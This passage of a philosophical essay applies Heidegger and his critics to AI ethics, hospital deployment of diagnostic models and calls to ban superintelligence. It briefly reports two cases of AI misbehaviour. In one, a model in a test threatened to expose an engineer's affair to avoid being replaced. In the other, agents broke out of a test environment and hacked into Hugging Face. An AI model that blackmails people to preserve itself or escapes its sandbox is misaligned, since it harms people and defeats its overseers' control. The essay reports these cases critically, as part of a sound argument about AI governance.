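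Dreyfus and Spinosa worry about a life spent entirely on the interchange. They describe a group of teenagers who want to buy a CD. The one with the car matters most on the way to the shop, then the one with the money, and at home the one with the CD player. This is a pleasant afternoon, but people who always lived like this would be bundles of skills on call, with no settled idea of who they were. Borgmann thought devices cater to our desires, but Dreyfus and Spinosa think Heidegger saw something stranger coming, in which people would no longer have stable desires to cater to.

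Their standard is that no single way of dealing with things should drive out the rest. Dreyfus and Spinosa (2003), in *Further Reflections on Heidegger, Technology, and the Everyday*, say that Heidegger came to see such exclusion as the real danger, more than consumerism or the destruction of nature. Heidegger could have supplied this standard himself, since he complained in Munich that ordering drives out every other way of revealing. The minister can also use it to ask whether anyone will still be able to live with the river in some other way once her dam is built.

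But the standard applies to how the driver lives, while the political questions are mostly about the road. Suppose the state demolished forty houses to build the interchange. The families who lost their homes would have a complaint even if the driver's life were rich and varied. The essay gives no guidance on how much weight their complaint should carry.

Dreyfus, writing alone, says that people who are free of the urge to make everything efficient can "discuss the pros and cons" of each technology. This is close to the open debate Habermas calls for, but people need some idea of what counts as a pro. Dreyfus thought that a culture gets this from a shared example that shows everyone what matters, as the temple did for the Greeks, and that the Woodstock music festival of 1969 came close to providing a new one. He granted that a community formed around such an example can be disastrous if it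 is closed and totalitarian. A town that has to decide on a bypass next month can't wait for a new shared example and will have to argue about noise, money and houses.

### Feenberg's users

Andrew Feenberg, who studied under Marcuse in the late 1960s, thinks Heidegger was right that tools are never neutral but wrong to treat modern technology as a single fate. He mainly argues that technical reasons rarely leave only one workable design. Engineers in the early nineteenth century knew how to make steamboat boilers with thicker walls and safety valves, but owners preferred cheaper ones, which kept exploding. In 1852 the US Congress imposed safety standards. Since then a boiler likely to kill passengers has counted as badly made, although physics alone never settled how safe a boiler had to be.

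Users can also change a technology after its release. In the early 1980s the French telephone authority began giving households small terminals, called Minitels, connected to a network called Teletel. Its planners wanted to distribute information such as the telephone directory and train times. People soon used it to send each other messages, and Feenberg calls the result the world's first and largest electronic singles bar. Designers then built messaging into the system, and within a few years it seemed obvious that computers were for communication.

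AIDS patients changed something more serious, the way experimental drugs were tested and released. In the 1980s American researchers saw drug trials mainly as a way to get clean data. For many dying people, joining a trial was the only way to get a promising drug, and even then they might receive a placebo. Some shared their pills, which spoiled the data. Activists learned the statistics, won seats on the committees that planned the trials, and persuaded regulators to release some drugs to patients outside them. Patients with other incurable diseases had complained about the same obstacles for years. Feenberg thinks AIDS patients succeeded because the gay rights movement had already organised them.

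Some of the activists came to see a drawback to their success. In 1993 researchers on Concorde, a large European trial, reported that giving the drug AZT to infected people before they had symptoms brought no lasting benefit. The next year an activist group asked regulators not to rush the approval of a new drug before it had been tested in a larger trial, which infuriated other activists. By then patients were arguing about evidence with each other as well as with their doctors, and appealing to the essence of technology could not have settled the argument.

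Feenberg's standard is that people who have to live with a technology should have a say in its design. This standard comes from Marcuse and the democratic left. It could not have come from Heidegger, who doubted that democracy suited the technological age.

Giving users a say in design does not guarantee a good design. Minitel users got what they wanted, but the telephone authority, which charged by the minute, made a lot of money from their flirting. Tyler Veak, a critic on the left, objected that such local victories leave the world market unchanged, and that the market turns whatever people win into something to sell. Feenberg took this objection seriously in *Do We Need a Critical Theory of Technology?*, because he had hoped to take the left-wing position himself. The AIDS activists are a better answer to Veak than the Minitel users, because some of them lived longer as a result of what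 they won, regardless of what the drug companies earned.

### Whether Gestell can tell technologies apart

Feenberg's most quoted charge is that Heidegger "literally cannot discriminate between electricity and atom bombs". He supports it by arguing that Gestell is either an attitude people have towards their machines or something built into the machines. If it is an attitude, people could free themselves from it without changing any device, and Feenberg thinks decades of environmental campaigning have shown that this would be inadequate. If it is built into the machines, Heidegger ought to be able to say which features are at fault and how to build without them.

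Heidegger came close to naming such a feature when he complained that a power plant unlocks energy and stores it. Feenberg points out that this suggests a preference for technology that does not store up nature's power. The minister could act on that preference by refusing the high dam with its reservoir and licensing a run-of-river plant, which uses the current more or less as it comes. But Heidegger never proposed this as a general rule, and it would be a bad one, because it would also count against granaries and blood banks.

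Thomson (2000), in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, defends Heidegger. He insists, as Heidegger did, that Gestell is a destiny but not a fate. He also thinks Heidegger does have a criterion for judging devices, which is releasement. A device fails it if we can't let go of the device whenever we choose.

Thomson's example is the Amish, Christian communities in North America who are cautious about new machines but do not reject them all. They may live with a new device for years before deciding whether to keep it. They have accepted electric barbecues and refused cars, and some leave their mobile phones in the outhouse overnight so that calls won't interrupt the family.

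The Amish choose carefully between technologies, but according to the account that Thomson quotes, they do so by asking what will build solidarity and what will pull them apart. Solidarity is a norm about how people should live together. The barbecue passes because it brings the neighbours round, and whether the Amish could let go of it at any time matters little. Thomson himself notes that the test of being able to let go of a technology needs refinement, because nobody can let go of a pacemaker. The test also permits too much. A landlord who spies on his tenants with hidden cameras could easily give up the cameras, but the tenants would still want a law against them. Like the driver's freedom on the interchange, releasement concerns the person using the device and leaves out the people it is used on.

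Feenberg first replied in *Constructivism and technology critique* (2000), where he said that nostalgia clouds Heidegger's work despite his followers' efforts to make him progressive. He kept only Heidegger's interest in the everyday experience of using technology, which he used to contrast managers who control a system with the people who have to work inside it. After a second exchange with Thomson, he replied again in *The Ontic and the Ontological in Heidegger's Philosophy of Technology*. "Ontic" refers to particular things, such as a typewriter or a dam, and "ontological" refers to the understanding of Being within which they show up. Thomson had conceded that some of Heidegger's judgments about particular technologies were flawed but held that this left his ontology intact. Feenberg argued that the flawed judgments came from the ontology.

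Feenberg is right about the worst case. In Bremen, Heidegger put mechanised farming and the gas chambers on the same level because he asked only how things showed up in each, and on that question he found no difference. But his dislike of the typewriter did not follow from his ontology. Someone could accept everything he says about Gestell and still like typewriters, just as Dreyfus and Spinosa accept it and like motorway bridges. Gestell doesn't settle such judgments, so a person who relies on it alone will tend to fall back on the tastes he already had, which for Heidegger included writing his books by hand and living without a television.

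Those who study particular technologies and those who defend Heidegger's ontology have argued ever since, with what Li and Hu (2025) call "scant results". This is unsurprising, because a defender of the ontology can classify any discovery about an actual machine as merely ontic.

Thomson has a better argument against Feenberg than the one about the Amish. He asks what democratic control of technology is for. If people want control for its own sake, they have only spread the will to mastery more evenly. If they want a different kind of future, as Feenberg says they do, they need some idea of what makes it better, and Heidegger at least asked about that. The villagers and the engineers could redesign the dam together and still think of the river only as a supply of power.

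Feenberg can reply that they are more likely to think of it if the people who fish there are present. His advice to the minister is also the most practical that any of these philosophers offers. He would have her bring in the villagers before the engineers finish their drawings, while it still costs little to lower the wall or add a passage for the salmon. If the meetings only cause delay and the fish die anyway, she will know that the advice was poor. But the advice is about how to build a dam, and some of the villagers will come to the first meeting to oppose building one at all.

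## Releasement as advice about AI

The villagers who come to oppose the dam want to discuss whether anyone should build it at all. Several recent readers of Heidegger think he is most useful on this kind of question. They recommend releasement, or something close to it, to people who use, build or buy artificial intelligence. In Messkirch, Heidegger spoke to townspeople who had no influence over reactors, so he could offer them almost nothing but an attitude. But if a data scientist can decide whether a hospital gets a new model, a change in her attitude could change what happens to patients.

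### Getting the most for the least

In *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025), Thomson argues that modern people first tried to master the things around them and have since begun to treat themselves as material to improve. He thinks they live under an "optimization imperative", a constant pressure to get the most for the least. His best example is a student who sees a degree as a way to get the best-paid job for the least work, and so has every reason to cheat by letting ChatGPT write her essay. Thomson expects such cheating to disappear only when teachers show students that education develops abilities they need for a meaningful life.

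That is probably true of some students, but another student may love philosophy and cheat anyway because she worked a night shift and the essay is due at nine. She needs a later deadline or more money.

Thomson recommends what Heidegger called a "free relation" to technology. People who have it treat things as richer in meaning than anyone could exhaust, and use devices to bring out some of that meaning, as a biologist does with a microscope. Even a chatbot can help if someone uses it to examine our technological ambitions. But Thomson would rather read great writers than order a story in their style, because such a story only serves the tastes he already has. He also warns that cynicism about technology keeps people from learning about it. He thinks nobody has to wait for a god or a new age, because the new understanding of Being has been arriving since Hölderlin and Van Gogh.

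Thomson addresses this advice mainly to readers, students and teachers. Its standard is a meaningful life, in which people respond to things and don't merely impose their wishes on them. The standard comes from Heidegger, with help from Dreyfus's account of how people acquire skills. It works well for deciding how to spend an evening, but it is less useful for judging how AI is used on other people. Thomson mentions a program for screening job applicants that added points for "baseball" and deducted them for "softball", because it had learned from a company that favoured men. He rightly objects to the discrimination. But the softball player could complain that the company treated her unfairly, and her complaint would be justified even if the managers had a perfectly free relation to their software.

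He recommends retraining programmes for the more than three million drivers in the United States who may lose their jobs to self-driving vehicles. This proposal is definite enough to test by checking whether the retrained drivers find work, but a politician might make the same proposal without knowing anything about Heidegger.

Thomson denies that Heidegger gives anyone an excuse for inaction. He concedes, though, that a patient may die of the symptoms while the doctors look for the underlying cause, and that Heidegger paid too little attention to the symptoms. He also credits generations of activists with real progress in controlling nuclear weapons, although Heidegger had told his audience in Messkirch that no commission or conference could brake the atomic age. Thomson still holds that the development of technology is not within humanity's direct control. The word "direct" leaves room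 for treaties, which his example of nuclear weapons requires. He is therefore less open than Heidegger to the charge of encouraging submission, partly because he disagrees with Heidegger on these points.

### What a trained model takes for granted

In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026), who teaches data science at the University of Virginia, addresses the people who build AI models. He thinks every trained model contains assumptions about the world that nobody has written down. Physicists could argue about Newton's laws because Newton had stated them, but nobody can argue in the same way about a network's assumptions, which lie in billions of numbers that a computer adjusted during training.

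One of Shakeri's examples is the common practice of training a model to make the average squared error as small as possible. If *Y* is the real outcome and *c* the prediction, this average is E[(*Y* − *c*)²], which equals the variance of *Y* plus (E[*Y*] − *c*)². The prediction doesn't affect the variance, so the error is smallest when *c* is the mean of *Y*. Suppose that among patients with identical records, half recover from an operation in two days and half in ten. The model will predict six days, although no patient takes six. Shakeri compares this to what Heidegger called levelling, the way public opinion reduces every possibility to the average.

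Shakeri knows that statisticians can build a model that predicts both outcomes with their probabilities. He replies that such remedies only improve the calculation and don't address whether to calculate at all. This is unconvincing for the operation, because a nurse planning for free beds needs the better calculation. His case is stronger on fairness. Engineers can require that a model's results for two groups differ by no more than a fixed amount, which makes justice one quantity to balance against accuracy. But if a bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, she may want an explanation and an apology, which a smaller difference between groups doesn't provide.

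He advises data scientists to keep a critical distance from the assumptions in their models, treat metrics as tools, leave room for what nobody can calculate, and recognise when they should not deploy a model even though they could. He also wants students to find out who collected a dataset and why, and to study cases in which optimising was the wrong choice.

Shakeri prefers this attitude to "alignment", the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. He argues that a model is equipment, like a calculator, so nobody needs to make it care. He adds that it cannot care anyway, because it cannot die and has nothing at stake. He thinks engineers should calibrate it to serve the human being who is morally responsible for using it, and that a human being should make every decision with irreversible consequences.

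Shakeri's standard is harder to identify than Thomson's. He describes a triage program that keeps costs down by denying care to expensive patients, and says the mistake is to treat human care as a problem of allocating resources. But when a ward has one free bed and two patients, the staff have to allocate the bed. The program is wrong because it allocates care by cost and ignores need. Shakeri needs a principle of fairness to make that objection, and a general suspicion of calculation doesn't provide one.

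### What AI was supposed to be unable to do

Both authors support their advice with claims about the limits of AI, and some of these claims now look doubtful. Thomson tested ChatGPT-4, which produced feeble jokes about philosophers. He concluded that superintelligent AI was nowhere in sight, and that the best human thought goes well beyond what machines will probably ever reach on their own. In July 2025, five months after his book appeared, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad is for school pupils, so the result did not show that machines could match the best mathematicians. But models have improved a great deal since then, and his prediction looks much less likely to hold.

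Such rapid progress weakens one of Thomson's arguments. He fears that readers will get used to machine-made stories that are about 70 per cent as good as those of the best writers. If machines close that gap, he loses this reason for preferring human writers. But he also argues that people grow by working hard at something they care about and feeling terrible when it goes wrong, and this argument doesn't depend on how good machines become. A pianist keeps practising even though she owns better recordings, and a student has the same reason to write her own essay.

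Shakeri claims that an AI system cannot recognise when optimising is inappropriate or question the goal it has been given. But if asked whether a hospital should rank its patients by cost, a current chatbot will raise sensible objections. Shakeri could reply that the chatbot only imitates people who care. Perhaps it does, but then his claim is about the system's feelings, and a hospital first needs to know how the system will behave.

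The comparison with a calculator is misleading for the same reason. In the 2025 system card for its model Claude Opus 4, the AI company Anthropic described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails saying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and it often threatened to reveal the affair. Engineers don't need to test a calculator for such behavior. Shakeri may still be right that engineers can correct such faults without first giving a machine a conscience. But the engineers had to look for this fault, and people who think of a model as a hammer may not do that.

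### A hospital that could use its model

Suppose a hospital has developed a model that detects a dangerous disease from scans. In a trial that includes 1,000 patients with the disease, doctors working alone find 800 cases and the model finds 920, with no more false alarms than the doctors. The data scientist who built the model has worked on it for three years, and the director wants to introduce it next month.

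Shakeri's advice is valuable to her at this point. After three years she badly wants the model to be used, and releasement makes it easier for her to consider that it might not be. If she treats the figure of 920 as a tool, she will ask what it leaves out. If she also looks into where the scans came from, she may learn that nearly all of them were made in the city, while a tenth of the patients in the trial live in a farming region with older machines. She then separates the results:

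| Patients with the disease | Found by doctors | Found by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 900 from the city | 720 | 855 |
| 100 from the farming region | 80 | 65 |
| All 1,000 | 800 | 920 |

The model is much better for most patients and worse for a minority. The data scientist could introduce it only in the city, delay it until she has more scans, or introduce it everywhere because it finds 120 more cases in total. Two people with equally admirable detachment could disagree about which to choose, and they could not use Shakeri's advice to settle it.

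A regulator can't approve or reject an attitude. She needs the separate figures, and a rule about whether a hospital may accept worse care for some patients in exchange for better care for others. She also needs to know who must report mistakes, and to have the power to withdraw the model. The company must be able to see her reasons and challenge them in court. The difference between 80 and 65 is the best evidence the farming patients have, although Shakeri has a low opinion of turning justice into numbers.

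A patient from the farming region needs to know that the hospital uses the model. He should be able to ask for a doctor to examine his scan, and get compensation if the hospital has harmed him. Shakeri mentions that researchers on fair algorithms have called for ways to contest decisions, meaningful human review, and a role for affected communities in design. He takes this as a sign that justice needs more than optimisation. These proposals are much closer to what Habermas and Feenberg wanted than to anything in Heidegger.

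City patients could also have a complaint, because if the data scientist holds the model back out of scruple, doctors working alone will miss 135 cases among them that the model would have found. Restraint can easily seem like the mature choice when the people it harms never learn that there was an alternative. Anyone who advises on when not to deploy should therefore also advise on when holding back is wrong, which Shakeri does not do.

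His advice works best where accuracy is not in dispute. A model might predict an untreatable form of dementia ten years ahead. Many people would prefer not to know, and a data scientist who thinks only about accuracy could easily overlook this. Even so, someone would have to ask patients to find out what they want.

Shakeri's demand for a human decision-maker suggests a similar conclusion, though he doesn't pursue it. He argues that only someone who can suffer the consequences of a mistake should make an irreversible decision. In a hospital, the patient suffers those consequences far more than the doctor who signs the form. His argument is therefore a better reason for requiring the patient's consent than for requiring the doctor's signature.

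### Dignity, autonomy and freedom

Some of Heidegger's admirers want institutions to practise releasement as well, as an ethical framework for AI. They want a hospital or employer to ask, before adopting a system, how the system makes people appear, whether it treats them mainly as stock, and whether someone with an attitude of letting be would accept, change or refuse it. They recommend audits, oversight boards and pauses before deployment. In medicine, they would accept a model that helps doctors but not one that replaces doctors' judgement. These recommendations are more useful to a minister than Thomson's advice about reading.

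The framework depends on human dignity, because a system fails if it violates people's worth by reducing them to data. Heidegger understands dignity as keeping watch over how things come to light, which gives no rule about what a hospital may do to a patient. The idea that each person has a worth beyond any price and may not be used merely as a means comes from Immanuel Kant. Heidegger can help people notice that a hospital has begun to treat patients as stock, but they need Kant or someone like him to explain why it may not do so even if efficiency improves.

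Autonomy is even harder to derive from Heidegger. In ethics the word usually means a person's right to govern her own life, and releasement involves giving up much of the will to govern. Thomson lists too much emphasis on autonomy and self-reliance among the harms that modern thinking has caused. Yet few of Heidegger's admirers would want to abandon the rule that doctors need a patient's consent before they operate.

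Freedom is one of Heidegger's own concepts, but for him it means listening to what addresses us and being able to let go of our devices. A patient could be fully free in this sense, inwardly independent of the technology, and still have no say when the hospital runs an AI model on his scans without asking him.

The framework's advocates admit that it gives no clear policy and treat this as a sign of its depth. A nurse who has to decide whether to follow an alert would probably prefer clearer guidance. The audits and boards could help her, but a hospital can adopt them for ordinary safety reasons. Auditors and board members will also need standards for what to look for, and releasement again relies on dignity to supply them.

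### A condition for judging well

A defender can reply that releasement may be something people need in order to judge technology well, even though it was never meant to tell them what to decide. In the same way, a judge should be sober, although sobriety doesn't teach her the law. Thomson comes close to this view when he says that a free relation to technology would let people face its problems with less anxiety and more openness to unusual solutions.

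This is a good defence, and it explains what happened in the hospital. The data scientist separated the figures because she was willing to find that her model was not ready. A rule requiring separate figures would have had the same effect, but somebody had to notice the problem before anyone could write the rule. An attitude can also help where no rule exists yet, which is common with a technology that changes every few months.

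We know that judges should be sober because we can compare their decisions with the law and see that drunk judges do worse. A hospital group could test releasement in a similar way, by giving half its data scientists Shakeri's course and seeing which half finds more of the faults in its models before those faults harm a patient. But to count faults, the group must already have standards of accuracy, fairness and consent that define what a fault is. The defence therefore succeeds only if something else supplies the standards. Heidegger wouldn't have welcomed the test, since he dismissed attempts to assess the age as more technological behaviour.

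Releasement is also probably not necessary. The AIDS activists who changed drug trials were neither calm nor detached, yet they judged the trials well enough to improve them. A regulator with no interest in the meaning of technology can ask for separate figures because her checklist requires it. Releasement is more likely to help those who profit from a machine or have spent years on it, because they find it hardest to stop.

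Treating releasement as a condition for everyone is risky, because a developer could tell an angry patient that he is still thinking calculatively and isn't ready to judge. The patient could be right about the model even if he is attached to his own survival. Schürmann's followers could dismiss their critics in much the same way.

If releasement is only a helpful attitude, it doesn't promote inaction or submission. A data scientist who has it can act, object to her director and support a strict law. But it still supplies no standards, and its defenders now agree that it wasn't meant to.

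### Several kinds of AI

The philosopher Yuk Hui calls for different machines more than for a different attitude. Heidegger told *Der Spiegel* that a reversal of the technological world could come only from the European tradition that produced it. Hui answered in *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016) that there has never been just one kind of technology. He calls his alternative "cosmotechnics", meaning that people's tools always express some view of the cosmos and of how to live. One of his examples is an old Chinese story in which a cook's skill is also a lesson in how to live. The cook's knife stays sharp for nineteen years because he finds the gaps between the joints and never forces the blade.

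From this Hui derives the idea of "technodiversity", the coexistence of several technological cultures. In an interview with the Basque magazine Argia, he compares it to biodiversity and says that people can't protect birds without thinking about technology, such as the pesticides farmers use. He asks how to promote a diversity of artificial intelligences, since he sees none at present. HumanXAI's *Yuk Hui and the Architecture of Algorithmic Control* (2026) reports that he considers regulation alone insufficient, and presents technodiversity to European policymakers as a way to develop new technologies from local communities and non-Western traditions.

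Developing different kinds of AI goes beyond Heidegger, because governments and engineers could start on it now. Having a choice of suppliers isn't enough, since two companies on different continents can train the same kind of network on much the same text. Variety also has a practical advantage, because if every hospital used the same model, they would all miss the same kinds of cases, whereas different models might catch each other's mistakes.

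But technological variety is not always an improvement. A secret police force could build a surveillance system that took nothing from Silicon Valley and expressed an ancient tradition of obedience. Dugin, too, wants each civilisation to have its own truth. Hui recognises this danger and discusses the Japanese philosophers of the Kyoto School, some of whom wanted to overcome European modernity and ended up supporting their country's war. To reject the surveillance system, he needs a norm that holds across cultures.

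In his latest book, *Kant Machine* (2026), Hui turns to Kant, who tried to provide such norms. He asks what could count as an intelligent machine, whether machines can be moral, and whether there is an algorithm for perpetual peace. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Yuk Hui Publishes New Book Kant Machine* describes Kant's philosophy as the book's framework for understanding AI, and e-flux (2026) explains that Hui applies Kant's questions about human beings to machines. Hui no longer relies on Heidegger when he asks about morality and peace, though he has not become a Kantian about everything.

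Hui also doubts that larger datasets will automatically produce machines that know more. In Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui*, an account of an interview from July 2026, he illustrates this with Jorge Luis Borges's story "Funes the Memorious". Funes remembers every leaf he has seen, but he can hardly think, because thinking requires ignoring differences. The story is a fair warning about a model that has only memorised its training scans and fails on scans from older machines, but it doesn't fit the best systems of late 2026, which can prove theorems that were not in their data. Hui may still be right that larger datasets are not enough by themselves, since developers also changed how they train these systems.

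Hui gives more people a possible role than the other authors do, because local communities would help shape the technology. He is less clear about who speaks for a community when its members disagree. The farming region might want its own diagnostic model, built with its doctors and trained on its patients' data. That could take years, and the region's council would have to decide whether the hospital should use the existing model in the meantime.

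## Calls to pause or prohibit advanced AI

A regional council that decides which AI model its hospital uses still can't decide which models companies build. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a demand for a ban on building superintelligence. The term means AI that would far surpass every human at nearly every mental task. A hasty critic could call the signatories quietists, as critics have called Heidegger, because they want something left unbuilt.

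### One sentence and two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Its signatories fear that people could lose their economic usefulness, civil liberties, dignity and control over events, and that superintelligence might even cause human extinction. They expect great benefits from other AI tools, so they are not trying to stop AI as a whole.

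More than 71,000 people have signed a call to prohibit advanced AI. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the first signatories the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, signed alongside Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser. The signatories agree on very little else, which doesn't make them right but does make it hard to dismiss their demand as the programme of one party.

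Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says in Hardin's announcement that this is not a ban "in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description leaves out the condition about public support, under which a superintelligence that every expert considered safe would still be illegal if most people did not want it.

The institute has also defined superintelligence in two ways. In the statement, it is AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while in Hardin's announcement it only has to do so on "most" of them. A machine that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and medicine but wrote poor novels might meet only the second definition. Models have improved so fast that lawmakers may soon have to choose between the two definitions.

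### What followed the letter of 2023

The institute had made a simpler demand in March 2023, when it asked all AI laboratories in an open letter to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. According to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express, Bengio and Elon Musk signed the letter, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who study the ethics of AI, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical threats and ignored existing misuse of AI.

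The laboratories kept training, and in July 2023 Musk announced his own AI company. The letter had also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause, but no government did.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them to learn how to control later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair criticism of a fixed-length pause, which ends on schedule whether or not anyone has learned anything.

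The 2025 statement would lift its prohibition when certain conditions are met, rather than on a set date. Unlike the speakers in Heidegger's dialogue on releasement, the signatories know what they are waiting for and could tell if the conditions had been met or if there was no sign of progress toward them.

### A lawsuit and a bill

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that runs a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the incident a warning shot. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to ban superintelligence "instead of waiting for another".

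On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and three other non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing frontier AI. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, the legal term for harm to public health and enjoyment. They also quote the companies' leaders as saying that AI could destroy civilisation.

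Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that the plaintiffs want the court to forbid each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its own best current model. This limit is definite, but it would protect the leading company's advantage, because a company that had fallen behind could not build what its rival already sells. Judges would also have to decide whether a model that is better at chemistry but worse at law counts as more capable.

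Phil Aroneanu, who heads one of the groups, says that a freeze must define which work is forbidden and that government inspectors need the power to check compliance and stop violations, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks halt to new AI model development*. He also wants an agreement with China so that a pause would not weaken the United States.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would make companies pause advanced AI until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, and it would permanently ban superintelligence. Some offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. Neither chamber has passed the bill, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027. Perrigo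 (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that members of the British parliament have their own bill.

The American bill counts a system as advanced if its developer used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 317 years for that, and 10,000 such chips running at full speed would need about twelve days. The rule would therefore cover firms with large data centres but not most university laboratories. The pause is rather blunt, because it would bar developers from modifying or fine-tuning the systems it covers. A developer who found a dangerous fault in a model might break the law by retraining it.

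### The three questions put to the statement

The signatories ask for a prohibition on one kind of machine. They refer to the companies only as "leading AI companies" and don't say who should impose the prohibition. Only governments can, so lawmakers would have to act first and the companies would then have to comply. Somebody would also have to draft the law, inspect the data centres and prosecute offenders, so this is hardly a call for inaction. It gives some guidance to a member of Congress who has to vote on the Sanders bill but none to a hospital director with a diagnostic model, though the signatories never claimed it would help there.

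Many facts could count against the demand. An economist might show that delaying superintelligence would lead to more deaths, because the cures it would find would come later. A diplomat might show that an American ban would only move the work to countries with weaker safeguards. If a researcher learned how to control systems far more capable than today's, her result would be a reason to end the ban by the signatories' own standard, and they could not dismiss it by telling her that she had misunderstood the essence of technology.

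Scientists and the public would both have a say in lifting the ban. The public has a larger role than in the Mainau Declaration, because it could keep the ban in force even against the advice of Nobel laureates.

Habermas complained that nobody could affirm or deny what Heidegger said about Being. That complaint does not apply to a demand that specifies an action, the reasons for it and the conditions under which the demand would lapse. The signatories may be wrong about superintelligence, but critics can point to the specific claims that are mistaken.

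### Habermas on designing children

In *The Future of Human Nature*, published in German in 2001, Habermas himself argued for forbidding genetic enhancement, by which parents would choose some of a child's traits before birth.

He began by distinguishing enhancement from treatment. A doctor who prevents a grave hereditary disease can assume that the future person would agree, but parents who select for musical talent can't, because their daughter may want a life without music.

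Parents also shape their children by bringing them up, and many are pushy, but a girl made to practise the violin can argue with her parents at fifteen and give it up at eighteen. Habermas thought she would have no such chance if they had shaped her genes to suit their wishes. She might find it hard to see herself as the sole author of her life, and her parents would have made a decision about her that she could not undo and could never make about them. Habermas considered this a threat to morality itself, because people who ask each other for reasons have to regard one another as equals.

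One could reply that nobody chooses her own genes. Habermas would say that a child who got hers by chance does not have to live with another person's plan for her. That difference is real, but it matters more for narrow talents than for something like a good memory, which helps in almost any life. Habermas answered that even a good memory can be a curse if it leaves a person unable to forget. Borges's character Funes, who remembers everything, is an example. Most parents would probably still take the risk.

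Habermas, who accused Heidegger of teaching submission, is himself arguing for restraint here. He did not object to restraint when there were good reasons for it, only to people submitting without reasons. Heidegger had voiced alarm at much the same prospect in Messkirch, but he proposed no law against it. Habermas specified which interventions a legislature should forbid and which it should allow, and he replied to his critics in a postscript.

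Part of Habermas's case also supports the statement on superintelligence. He was especially worried about decisions that some people make for others who can never undo them. If a superintelligence escaped human control, everyone born later would have to live with a choice made by a few companies. The parallel is limited, because a machine is not part of anyone's body and engineers can withdraw most AI systems that turn out badly. His reasoning supports a ban only to the extent that the signatories are right that losing control would be irreversible.

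### Who would measure consensus and support

Habermas could still criticize the statement. He thought a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a free discussion, so he cared a great deal about how people reach agreement. The signatories don't say who would establish that scientists agree, how many dissenters a consensus can have, or how anyone would measure public support.

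The institute's own poll of Americans shows how easily this can go wrong. Hardin reports that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5 per cent supported the present lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have reached that figure by subtracting the 5 per cent from 100, which counts people who were undecided, or who wanted only mild rules, as opponents of the race. An organisation that campaigns for a ban should not measure whether the public is ready to lift it. The poll also covered only Americans, who make up about 4 per cent of the people a superintelligence would affect.

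Governments have dealt with similar problems before. In 1988 they set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to report on what climate scientists know and where they disagree. Its authors have to respond to reviewers' comments, and the panel publishes both the comments and the responses, so outsiders can check how an objection was handled. Before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion, an assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens listened to experts and campaigners over five weekends and then made recommendations. Lawmakers could include a procedure like either of these in a ban on superintelligence.

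It is harder to see how scientists could agree that a superintelligence is safe before anyone has built one. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, oppose approving models one at a time, arguing that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. If they are right, scientists may never reach a consensus, and the conditional ban would become permanent.

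The signatories could compare superintelligence to a new drug. A company may not sell a drug until it can show that the drug is safe, and few people think this unfair merely because some drugs never pass. The comparison is imperfect because drug companies may test a new drug on a few volunteers, whereas a ban on developing superintelligence would also prevent such trials. Researchers would have to learn what they could from weaker systems. Amodei unintentionally supports the signatories on this point when he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If he is right, research on weaker systems should be far more useful than it was in 2023.

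No single sentence could contain all these procedures, and campaigners rarely start with them. People who demanded votes for women did not first have to explain how polling stations would work. Habermas's objection amounts to a list of things that lawmakers would have to settle, and it would defeat the signatories' call only if they refused to discuss procedure.

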